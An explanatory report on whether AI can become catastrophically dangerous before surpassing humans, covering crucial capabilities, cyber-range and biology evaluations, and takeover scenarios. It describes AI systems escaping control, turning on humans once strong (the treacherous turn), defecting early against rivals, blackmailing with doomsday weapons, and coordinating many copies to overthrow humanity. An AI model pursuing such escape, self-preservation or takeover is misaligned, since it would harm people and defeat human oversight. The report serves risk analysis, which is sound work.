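# Whether AI becomes dangerous before it surpasses humans, and the risk from weaponised AI

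## What counts as dangerous, and what counts as more capable than humans

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as recognising faces, translating text or writing programs. Some researchers think it could one day kill very large numbers of people or take control of the world from humans. The best-known writing on that danger concerns machines far cleverer than any person. A separate question is whether AI could do comparable damage earlier, while people are still better than it at many things. This matters in practice because anyone who expects danger only from superhuman machines has a reason to delay defences until such machines are near. Meanwhile, armed forces are fitting much more limited systems to their weapons.

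Writers disagree about whether AI will become dangerous before it becomes more capable than humans, in good part because they differ on when each will happen.

### Degrees of ability

A narrow AI works in one domain or a few and is weak or useless outside them. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, cannot hold a conversation. A human-level AI would do roughly the full range of human intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. The research literature mostly calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is the level above AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom.

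That leaves open which humans set the mark for human level. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the company Google DeepMind, take the median person on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult. In 2023 another Google DeepMind team, Morris and colleagues, had proposed a ladder of levels to which later papers often refer, and which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out like this:

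| Level | Minimum performance across tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Because the thresholds are minimums, a general system cannot reach a higher level by excelling at a single task. Existing systems are above human level at some tasks and below it at others, which this report calls uneven capability (engineers tend to say "jagged"). Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests that psychologists use on people to score AI models on ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57%, against 27% for GPT-4 from 2023. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new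 long-term memories. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so these totals are out of date, but the unevenness remains. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman on many tasks from the outset.

A single score hides how uneven an AI system's abilities are. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing ten mental faculties separately, comparing the system on each with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the share of those people it beats. Measured this way, AI may surpass humans at different faculties on different dates, possibly far apart.

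Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and fears of superintelligence are unfounded. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* answers that a machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala gives a reply more relevant to limited systems in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, where he argues that an AI could be a threat if it were superintelligent only in the dimensions that matter for harm. Kelly's premise then undermines his conclusion, because a system with many separate abilities can surpass humans in a dangerous one while it lags in the rest.

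### Degrees of harm, and the two thresholds

Bostrom measured danger by decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority, technological or otherwise, to achieve complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. An AI could destroy civilisation, and itself with it, without ever dominating the world. Sotala therefore added a lower threshold, major strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths.

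Turchin and Denkenberger set a higher threshold than Sotala in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, counting only human extinction or the end of civilisation. A plague that killed thirty million people would meet Sotala's threshold but fall far short of theirs. An AI can reach a lower threshold sooner, so two writers can disagree about whether danger comes early only because they differ on how many deaths count as a danger. Sotala does not treat the smaller disasters as a lesser topic, because a catastrophe that humanity survives could weaken institutions and make cooperation harder, leaving the world less able to cope if another AI project then failed.

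A little notation makes the comparison of the two moments easier to see. Let $s_i$ be a system's skill in field $i$ and $h_i$ the skill of the best humans in that field. Superintelligence requires

$$s_i \gg h_i \quad \text{for practically every } i.$$

For a catastrophe it may be enough that the system reaches a danger level in some harmful field $d$, such as cyberattack:

$$s_d \geq t_d(a, D) \quad \text{for some } d.$$

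The danger threshold $t_d$ falls as the system's access $a$ to the means of harm grows, and rises as the defences $D$ get stronger. AI could well become dangerous before it surpasses humans, because surpassing them requires greater capability in nearly all fields, while being dangerous requires enough capability in only one.

Skill in one harmful field may not be enough to make an AI dangerous. To carry out a large attack, someone has to plan over months, obtain materials, stay hidden and recover from setbacks. A system that is poor at any of these may never get to use the skill it excels at. If so, reaching $t_d$ requires many skills at once, and the condition for being dangerous is close to the condition for being more capable than humans. Most of the dispute is about how far this is true, and whether a human accomplice can supply whatever the AI lacks.

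Both thresholds also change over time. The human level rises as people get better tools, and it rises further if those tools include AI. Genewein and colleagues therefore define superintelligence against a fixed baseline. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The danger threshold can also rise. Once the owners of a power grid repair the faults in its software, an AI system that could have brought the grid down last year may no longer be able to.

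### Skill, access, cause and defences

The danger threshold has so far depended on skill, access and defences. Something also has to trigger the harm, whether a person's intent, a fault or the system's own aims.

Sotala calls such skills "crucial capabilities", meaning single abilities that could be enough to cause a catastrophe even if the AI is not generally superior to humans. He concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and assumes there are others. In his book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he says they could emerge at any point between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly define a "pandemic AI", able to engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and a "cyberwarfare AI", able to run complex campaigns against critical infrastructure. They note that such types could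 arrive before or after human-level AI. Evidence about which will come first has to come from measurements of actual models, since these are only definitions.

How much skill it takes to cause a catastrophe depends on access. Sotala's best example doesn't involve AI. A person with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence, while someone without an arsenal, laboratory or staff would need extraordinary ability to kill as many people. With enough access, the danger threshold drops to the level of an average adult or below. The example does not show that anyone would give an AI such authority, and the power in it also comes from the thousands of people who built the weapons and who carry out the orders. It does show that the danger depends partly on a political question, what people have connected the system to, as well as on the technical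 question of how able the system is.

An AI could gain access by escaping from developers who want to confine it, as is usually imagined, but Sotala thinks that people may just as well release it or put it in charge. They might do so because competitors are doing it, because they are criminals or terrorists, for ethical or philosophical reasons, or out of trust or desperation. He also describes a case in which nobody releases the AI. It officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, and no employee will risk their job by going against it.

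*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of how it plans to prevent "severe harm" to humanity, sorts risks by cause, using categories that apply to both weak and strong systems. In misuse, a person instructs the AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. The paper's example is an AI that runs a power grid, overloads a line in need of maintenance and burns it out. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems when no single one is at fault.

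The American stock market crash of May 2010 was a small case of that last kind. Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* recounts that the Dow Jones fell by more than 1,000 points, about 9%, in roughly five minutes, and that investigators concluded automated trading programs had made the fall worse by selling aggressively all at once. None of the programs was generally intelligent or had an aim its owner would have disowned, but their speed was enough to do harm. The market recovered most of the loss within twenty minutes, so the crash is a poor guide to catastrophes, but it does show that programs with very little intelligence can do harm faster than people can react.

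Shah and colleagues consider mistakes much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. They rely partly on the precaution of not deploying AI where the stakes are extreme. That is reasonable advice for a software company, but an army that uses AI to choose targets has already disregarded it, so their argument is less reassuring for military systems.

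The cause of the danger also affects how to measure it. If the danger is misuse, an evaluator can learn most of what matters about the system itself from a test of skill, because the malice comes from outside. If the danger is misalignment, the evaluator also needs to know how the system tends to behave. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will tend to do, but their ten-faculty profile covers only the former, so two systems with identical profiles could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

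How dangerous an AI is depends on the defences against it as well as its own abilities. Sotala observes, for example, that the level of offensive biological skill that would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. Some defences are built around the AI itself, such as secure storage of the model and refusal of harmful requests. Others are out in the world, and Shah and colleagues give the example of using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers exploit them. Falling computing costs increase the danger. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and a small group could afford a skill that only the richest organisations can afford now. But Genewein and colleagues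 also expect both attackers and defenders to use more AI as it gets cheaper, so a skill that is dangerous today might no longer work by then.

### Which comes first

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), AI first surpasses human ability and becomes dangerous as a result. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the argument. Its premises are that a rapid explosion in machine intelligence is a serious possibility, that the resulting system would have the means to control any resource on earth, including people, and that the system's abilities would not determine its aims, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. The argument concludes that the extinction of human civilisation is a plausible default outcome. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) also lists the premise that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage by being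 first.

Sotala objects to the role of superintelligence in this argument. Superintelligence is included because it is assumed to have whatever skills a takeover needs. An AI with only those skills would serve the argument equally well, and people who watch only for superintelligence could miss it.

Turchin and Denkenberger went further and tried to list the possible catastrophes for every level of ability. They distinguish three broad stages:

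- Narrow AI, which cannot improve itself. Their examples include an accident in critical infrastructure, help for bioterrorists and a wrong command to an army of robots. They also describe a computer virus with some narrow AI in it, and remark that if it attacked the control systems of nuclear weapons it would not have to infect many of them.
- Young AI, above most humans but below superintelligence. It is already improving itself and has to fight for its survival, and it might cause a catastrophe in order to escape or build a doomsday weapon for blackmail.
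- Mature AI, which has taken over the earth. At this stage the danger lies in what it does with its power, if its goals are bad or flawed.

Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme showed that a single remedy is unlikely to fit every stage. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work against a narrow AI, which depends mainly on the people who run it. However, they leave the relative probability of the scenarios to future work, so the length of their list doesn't indicate how large the risk is. They also rank AI on a single scale of power, but a system with uneven abilities can fall at several points on that scale at once.

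There are now three positions on whether AI becomes dangerous before it surpasses humans. The first is that catastrophe comes only with superhuman ability. An older and simpler version appears in the World Economic Forum's *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* (2018), which says narrow AI may beat humans at select tasks but "remains under human control". Human control offers little protection if the person in control is the attacker. A better argument is that humanity has armies, police and engineers who can shut machines down, and one of them would sooner or later stop a machine with serious gaps in its abilities. Gizmodo's article made roughly this argument about narrow AI, whose disasters it expected to be containable, "but just barely". *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It,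 Everyone Dies*, calls smarter-than-human AI lethally dangerous and maintains that nobody can know when it will arrive. The website is sometimes read as the purest case of the first position, but this claim is about superhuman AI and leaves open how much harm weaker systems could do.

The capability level that Google DeepMind's safety work targets fits poorly with the strict version of this view. Shah and colleagues plan for "Exceptional AGI", the fourth level on the scale above, meaning a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave novel risks from superintelligence for later. The level defines the scope of their plan and is not a precondition for severe harm, as they write that their risk areas apply to AI in general. Still, they think severe harm from misuse and misalignment is worth preparing for at a level where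 the best specialists may still be ahead. Whether such a system has "surpassed humans" depends on whether one compares it with most people or with the best.

The second position is that misuse will become a danger earlier than loss of control. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert with bad intentions needs only a model strong in biology to develop a new weapon, and that the first society-wide risks should come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". In its view, loss of control depends on AGI. This difference makes sense because a person misusing AI brings the motive, the plan and often the access, and needs the AI for only one missing capability. An AI acting against everyone's wishes has to supply all of these itself.

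The third position is that both can come early, and anyone who holds it must explain why a limited AI with misaligned aims would act before it was strong enough to win. Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on humans once it is strong, suggests that it would wait. Sotala argues that competition could make it act sooner. If several AI systems exist, each has a reason to move before a rival does, even with a slim chance of success, because waiting may leave it with none. In one of his scenarios, many such systems defect and all fail, but they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. This scenario requires systems that can reason about their rivals but are too weak to win, and Sotala presents it as a possibility without estimating its likelihood. The third position is also compatible with most of the danger coming later. Turchin and Denkenberger,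 who list more early catastrophes than anyone else here, expect the risk to peak between the first self-improving AI and the point when an AI or a group of them reaches global power.

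## Systems with one dangerous skill

Sotala's idea of a crucial capability suggests that an AI system may acquire a dangerous skill before AI surpasses people in general, because a catastrophe requires only certain skills and AI systems acquire skills unevenly. Few writers would reject this outright, since it is only a possibility, but writers disagree about how much sooner the dangerous skill would arrive.

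### The argument, premise by premise

A human attacker needs only certain skills to do harm. Someone who shuts down a hospital's computers has to understand computers, but doesn't need unrelated skills. Turchin (2021) argues in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* that the amount of skill required is also falling. He treats human extinction as partly a computational task, finding the simplest way to kill everyone, and expects this task to get easier as tools become more powerful. For example, better machines for reading and synthesising DNA make the work easier for any attacker, human or artificial. They also make vaccines easier to develop, so attackers may not gain on balance.

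Transformer compares a narrow but dangerous model to a toddler with a gun. The comparison depends on someone else having made the gun, loaded it and left it within reach.

There is good evidence that AI skills are uneven, even within a single field. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most advanced models, often before their release. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI notes that AI struggles with some hacking tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

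The skills are not independent, however. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by the time a human expert would need, and tracks how long a task the best models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software work in general, imply a doubling every 4.2 months. Such similar rates suggest that models are getting better at hacking largely because they are getting better at programming and reasoning. If so, a dangerous skill is likely to arrive with many harmless ones, and the interval between its arrival and general superiority could be shorter than the argument suggests.

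The length of that interval also depends on how many skills an attack requires. Suppose that a harmful plan $d$ needs a set of skills $B_d$, and let $\tau_j$ be the date on which AI becomes good enough at skill $j$ for that plan. Let $\sigma_i$ be the date on which AI becomes far better than the best humans in field $i$. Then

$$T_{\text{danger}} = \min_d \, \max_{j \in B_d} \tau_j, \qquad T_{\text{superiority}} = \max_i \sigma_i.$$

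AI becomes dangerous, at $T_{\text{danger}}$, when it has every skill needed for the easiest harmful plan. It becomes generally superior only when it surpasses humans in every field. Danger could come many years earlier if the easiest plan needs only one skill, but the two dates would be closer if it needs twenty, including patience, judgement and manual work. A human accomplice reduces the number of skills the AI needs, and better defences delay $T_{\text{danger}}$.

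### Cyberattack

The best evidence comes from cyberattacks, because researchers can build an imitation network, let a model attack it and measure how far it gets. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each of these puzzles tests one skill, while a real attack strings together dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged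 16.

The test measures whether a model can keep an attack going by itself once it has access to a small, weakly protected network. It doesn't measure whether the model could break in from outside or escape notice. Nobody was defending the network, and the test didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms.

By May a newer version of the same model had doubled the earlier version's completions. It also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The earlier version had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial ones. AISI then needed a harder target, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no planted way in.

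| Simulated network | Reported | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
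| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulated networks. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

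The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with attacks. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and it had automated protection but no security staff. One Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration mistake also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without passwords. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that breaking into an organisation is different from being given a starting point inside it.

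The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than they did in the test, for example with a bigger budget or a person steering them. This is compatible with the limits above, since real organisations may also be harder to attack than the test network was.

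Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the test network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

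Real attacks are harder to interpret than tests. In late 2026, separate AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which lost some online services for days. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from drafting an email to running the whole operation, so these cases are weak evidence of what a model can do alone.

Defenders can use the same tools, which is the usual reply to alarm about such results. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses for them: hardening systems, detecting and investigating attacks, and automating the response. According to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, if both sides had comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage would shift to whatever people can still add, such as niche skills, help from insiders, or operations that combine computers with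 physical equipment.

Attackers can still have the advantage when both sides have equal tools, because a defender has to find a flaw, write the repair and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Energy companies still run old systems not designed to connect to the internet. Most of the remedies have existed for years, but AI gives defenders less time to apply them.

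A December 2026 warning from America's National Security Agency (NSA) shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called this, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a joint statement with two other government offices, the NSA also said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* adds that nobody has made public what the companies found or how serious it is. The defenders heard about the weaknesses first, which is the best case for them, but replacing encryption everywhere is slow, and new encryption cannot protect data that spies have already copied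 and are keeping until they can read it.

OpenAI had reached its own conclusion about GPT-6 Astra before AISI published these results. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework for handling dangerous capabilities. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI's test is quite close to the second criterion, except that the target was a simulation that nobody was monitoring. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that OpenAI also puts GPT-6.2 Astra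 at the Critical level.

### Biology

The crucial-capability argument is harder to make for biological weapons than for network attacks, which happen entirely inside computers. Turchin thought an AI might design a pandemic virus with fairly little computation. Even if he was right, somebody would still have to make the virus in a laboratory, with equipment, materials and practical skill.

Sceptics therefore emphasise practical know-how, which people learn by doing laboratory work and seldom write down. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that tested whether AI can make up for a lack of it. They assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks, either with the help of AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

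The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn ordinary people into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they made no difference at all. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages amount to roughly four successes in one group and five in the other. A trial with so few successes could easily miss a moderate benefit. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance.

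The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and models have become much better at cyberattacks in the space of a year. Attackers can also be experts, who already have the practical skills and need the AI only for knowledge, which is what models are best at providing.

In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known kinds and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In 2026 it judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

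This finding doesn't contradict the trial. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved in the lab with 2025 models, while Anthropic judged how much a 2026 model could help people who already have money and training. The trial is more objective because it measured results, whereas Anthropic was assessing its own product, but Anthropic's judgement covers the more dangerous case. Even a skilled group with an excellent adviser would still have to obtain materials, produce a weapon in quantity and release it, and the authorities could notice at each step.

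### Persuasion

Persuasion requires no laboratory work. An AI that can persuade people could in principle get them to perform physical tasks, share their passwords and use their authority on its behalf, giving it access it otherwise lacks.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because they cost people money, whereas someone can say an argument convinced them without meaning it.

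AI has therefore beaten human specialists at persuasion, as the crucial-capability argument predicts. It's much less clear that this level of skill is dangerous. A donation is a small act that most people approve of. Talking a bank official or a soldier into breaking a rule is a different task, because the target has been trained to refuse, colleagues may check the decision and the penalty for giving in is severe. Large-scale manipulation would also have to compete with conflicting influences from news, family, political parties and other AI systems. Nobody has shown how much persuasive skill a catastrophe would take, so $t_d$ is even less certain for persuasion than for cyberattack or biology.

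Persuasive AI may cause some harm without any plan to do so. Transformer suggests that the emotional pull of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered its users to an extreme degree, may have played a role in several suicides. If so, a system that most people would not call intelligent seriously harmed individuals, though this is still very far from a catastrophe on Sotala's scale.

### What the same generation does badly

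An AI that broke into Zero Energy in every completed run may still do poorly at other long technical tasks. Models released a few months earlier did poorly at original research, one of the most valued of these tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents (models set up to act on their own over many steps) running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on Zero Energy, so a newer model might do better at research too.

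OpenAI's agents had trouble with long tasks as well. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, typically worked alone for about 15 hours on Zero Energy.

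A likely reason for the difference is that some goals are easy to check. A stolen password either works or it doesn't, so a model can try thousands of things and know at once when it has succeeded. Many mathematical proofs are also easy to check, and CBS News notes that AI models have recently solved century-old problems in mathematics. Research questions can't be checked this way, because somebody has to judge whether the result is interesting and whether the method answers the question. The agents fell short on these judgements.

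AI is likely to get ahead of people early in skills that are easy to check, such as breaking into computers and many of the steps in designing a molecule on a computer. Running a long campaign against a society is much harder to check, because the attacker gets slow and ambiguous feedback and often only one chance. On present evidence, AI is more likely to supply the strongest part of somebody else's attack than to run the whole attack itself.

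The models that did best in these tests are general-purpose language models, which also write essays and answer legal questions. The crucial-capability argument has therefore held up better for uneven systems than for narrow ones.

### Whose threshold has AI crossed?

OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-1 are thresholds that the developers use to decide when they must add protection. A developer therefore has good reason to set its threshold below the point of real danger and to act before it is certain. OpenAI was taking this kind of precaution when it said it could not rule out the Critical level. The later designation was a firmer judgement, and AISI's December results support it.

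No published result shows that a model has crossed the danger threshold by Sotala's standard of ten million deaths. Taking over a company's network can cause huge financial losses without killing anyone. To kill millions of people, a cyberattack would probably have to shut down electricity, water or hospitals across large regions and keep them down while engineers tried to restore them. AISI's closest test of this is Cooling Tower, a small simulated network with no defenders. In biology, Anthropic's judgement that its models can help well-resourced groups is worrying, but it describes an increase in risk from a level that nobody knows well.

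The lack of a catastrophe so far isn't strong evidence that the threshold is still far off. Turchin observes that global nuclear war has been possible for decades without happening. An AI could likewise have enough skill for some time before anyone with a motive used it for mass murder. He adds that if powerful systems become widely available, people will eventually try every possible use.

For now, most people can use the strongest models only through their developers, who can refuse requests and close accounts. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, for example, refuses advanced requests for hacking help. Developers have no such control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because users can remove the safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Haigh estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best ones, and that hacking ability comparable to Astra's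 will therefore probably be openly available during 2027. At that point, developers' controls will offer little protection, and the danger threshold will depend mostly on how well organisations have protected themselves.

### Turchin's forecast

Turchin wrote the first version of his paper in 2018. The journal *Futures* published it a year later without its predicted dates, because the reviewers feared that concrete predictions might encourage states to pursue AI. He restored them in 2021, by which time he thought states had already committed to pursuing AI. His main claim was that there was a 10% chance of "Dangerous AI" before 2030.

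He deliberately chose 10% rather than the more usual 50%. An engineer responsible for a bridge wants to know the earliest date it could collapse, because half of all such bridges will already have fallen by the median date. He argued that anyone who prepares for AI by the median forecast will likewise be too late half the time.

He reached the date by five methods, which he called partly independent:

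- Computing power comparable to that of a human brain would become available to AI researchers in the 2020s.
- Neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI, were growing fast enough to reach roughly human performance around 2025.
- In surveys, experts gave about a 10% chance of human-level AI before 2030.
- Several mathematical models of long-run history show growth that speeds up without limit, and they converge on a date between about 2025 and 2030.
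- The number of people who think about when AI will arrive has grown exponentially, so a person who asks the question probably lives near the end of the period of research.

The last method is the weakest. It assumes that the present is a random moment in the history of AI research. The field was 67 years old in 2018, which gives even odds of human-level AI by 2085. Turchin got 2025 by dividing the remaining time by ten, because the number of researchers had recently grown tenfold. That one adjustment moves the estimate by sixty years, so the method doesn't add much support, and Turchin himself called it speculation.

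Most of the evidence concerns human-level AI or an explosion of technology, but Turchin's definition of Dangerous AI is broader. It includes AI that can act alone and win most conflicts with people, AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and a state that has joined its government to an AI system. If the crucial-capability argument is right, AI could help with weapons well before it reaches human level, so methods that predict when human-level AI will arrive will tend to put the danger too late. For the narrower kind of danger, Turchin offered little more than a personal estimate that the first dangerous systems might appear in about five years and self-improving ones in about ten.

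He admitted in 2021 that the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had failed. He thought self-driving cars were the most direct route to near-human AI, but language models got further. He was right to expect that AI might be far better than people in some areas and worse in others, and that such a system could be dangerous.

Whether the main forecast has come true depends on which of his definitions of Dangerous AI one uses. He counted computer viruses among the weapons it could help to create, and by the loosest reading the results on Zero Energy and Anthropic's CB-1 finding already come close. By that reading, 10% was too low. His much stricter definition requires an AI that speeds up the creation of weapons of mass destruction by several orders of magnitude and makes a global catastrophe almost inevitable. No evidence of such an AI had been published by December 2026, and the forecast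 has three years left to run.

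## Large numbers of systems no more able than a person

AI might become dangerous without being better than people at anything, if there were enough of it. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), where "defeat" means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion by assuming superintelligence. Karnofsky assumes only human-level AI, able to do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and argues that it could defeat us through numbers.

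He assumes that people have built AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He asks whether they could win and leaves why they would try to other essays. Someone who thinks AI will never have such aims can therefore accept his conclusion and still expect no attack.

### How many copies

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting it on a vast amount of data. Running the finished model takes far less computing, and the developer can load it onto as many machines as are available. The computers that trained one model can therefore run a great many copies of it. If training takes $C$ arithmetic operations in total and each copy needs $r$ operations per second, the same amount of computing can run

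$$N = \frac{C}{r \times 3.15\times10^{7}}$$

copies for a year, because a year has about $3.15\times10^{7}$ seconds.

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such an AI would need. He assumed $10^{30}$ operations for training and $10^{14}$ per second for each copy, which gives

$$N = \frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15\times10^{7}} \approx 3.2\times10^{8},$$

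or about 320 million copies. He compares this with the American armed forces, which even with their reserves are less than a hundredth of that size, and with the world's working-age population, of which it would be 5–10%. The comparison is if anything too cautious, because a copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, over four times as many as a person in a full-time job.

No known training run has come near $10^{30}$ operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest one known in 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5\times10^{26}$. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run a human-level AI, that would be enough for about 160,000 copies, roughly the staff of one very large company. The number of copies is only an illustration, because Grok 4 is not a human-level AI and nobody knows how much computation running one will take.

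The result depends heavily on that running cost. Karnofsky's figure is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, though well within her range of uncertainty.

| Operations per second for each copy | Copies for a year, from $10^{30}$ | Copies for a year, from $5\times10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 3.2 billion | 1.6 million |
| $10^{14}$ | 320 million | 160,000 |
| $10^{15}$ | 32 million | 16,000 |
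| $10^{16}$ | 3.2 million | 1,600 |

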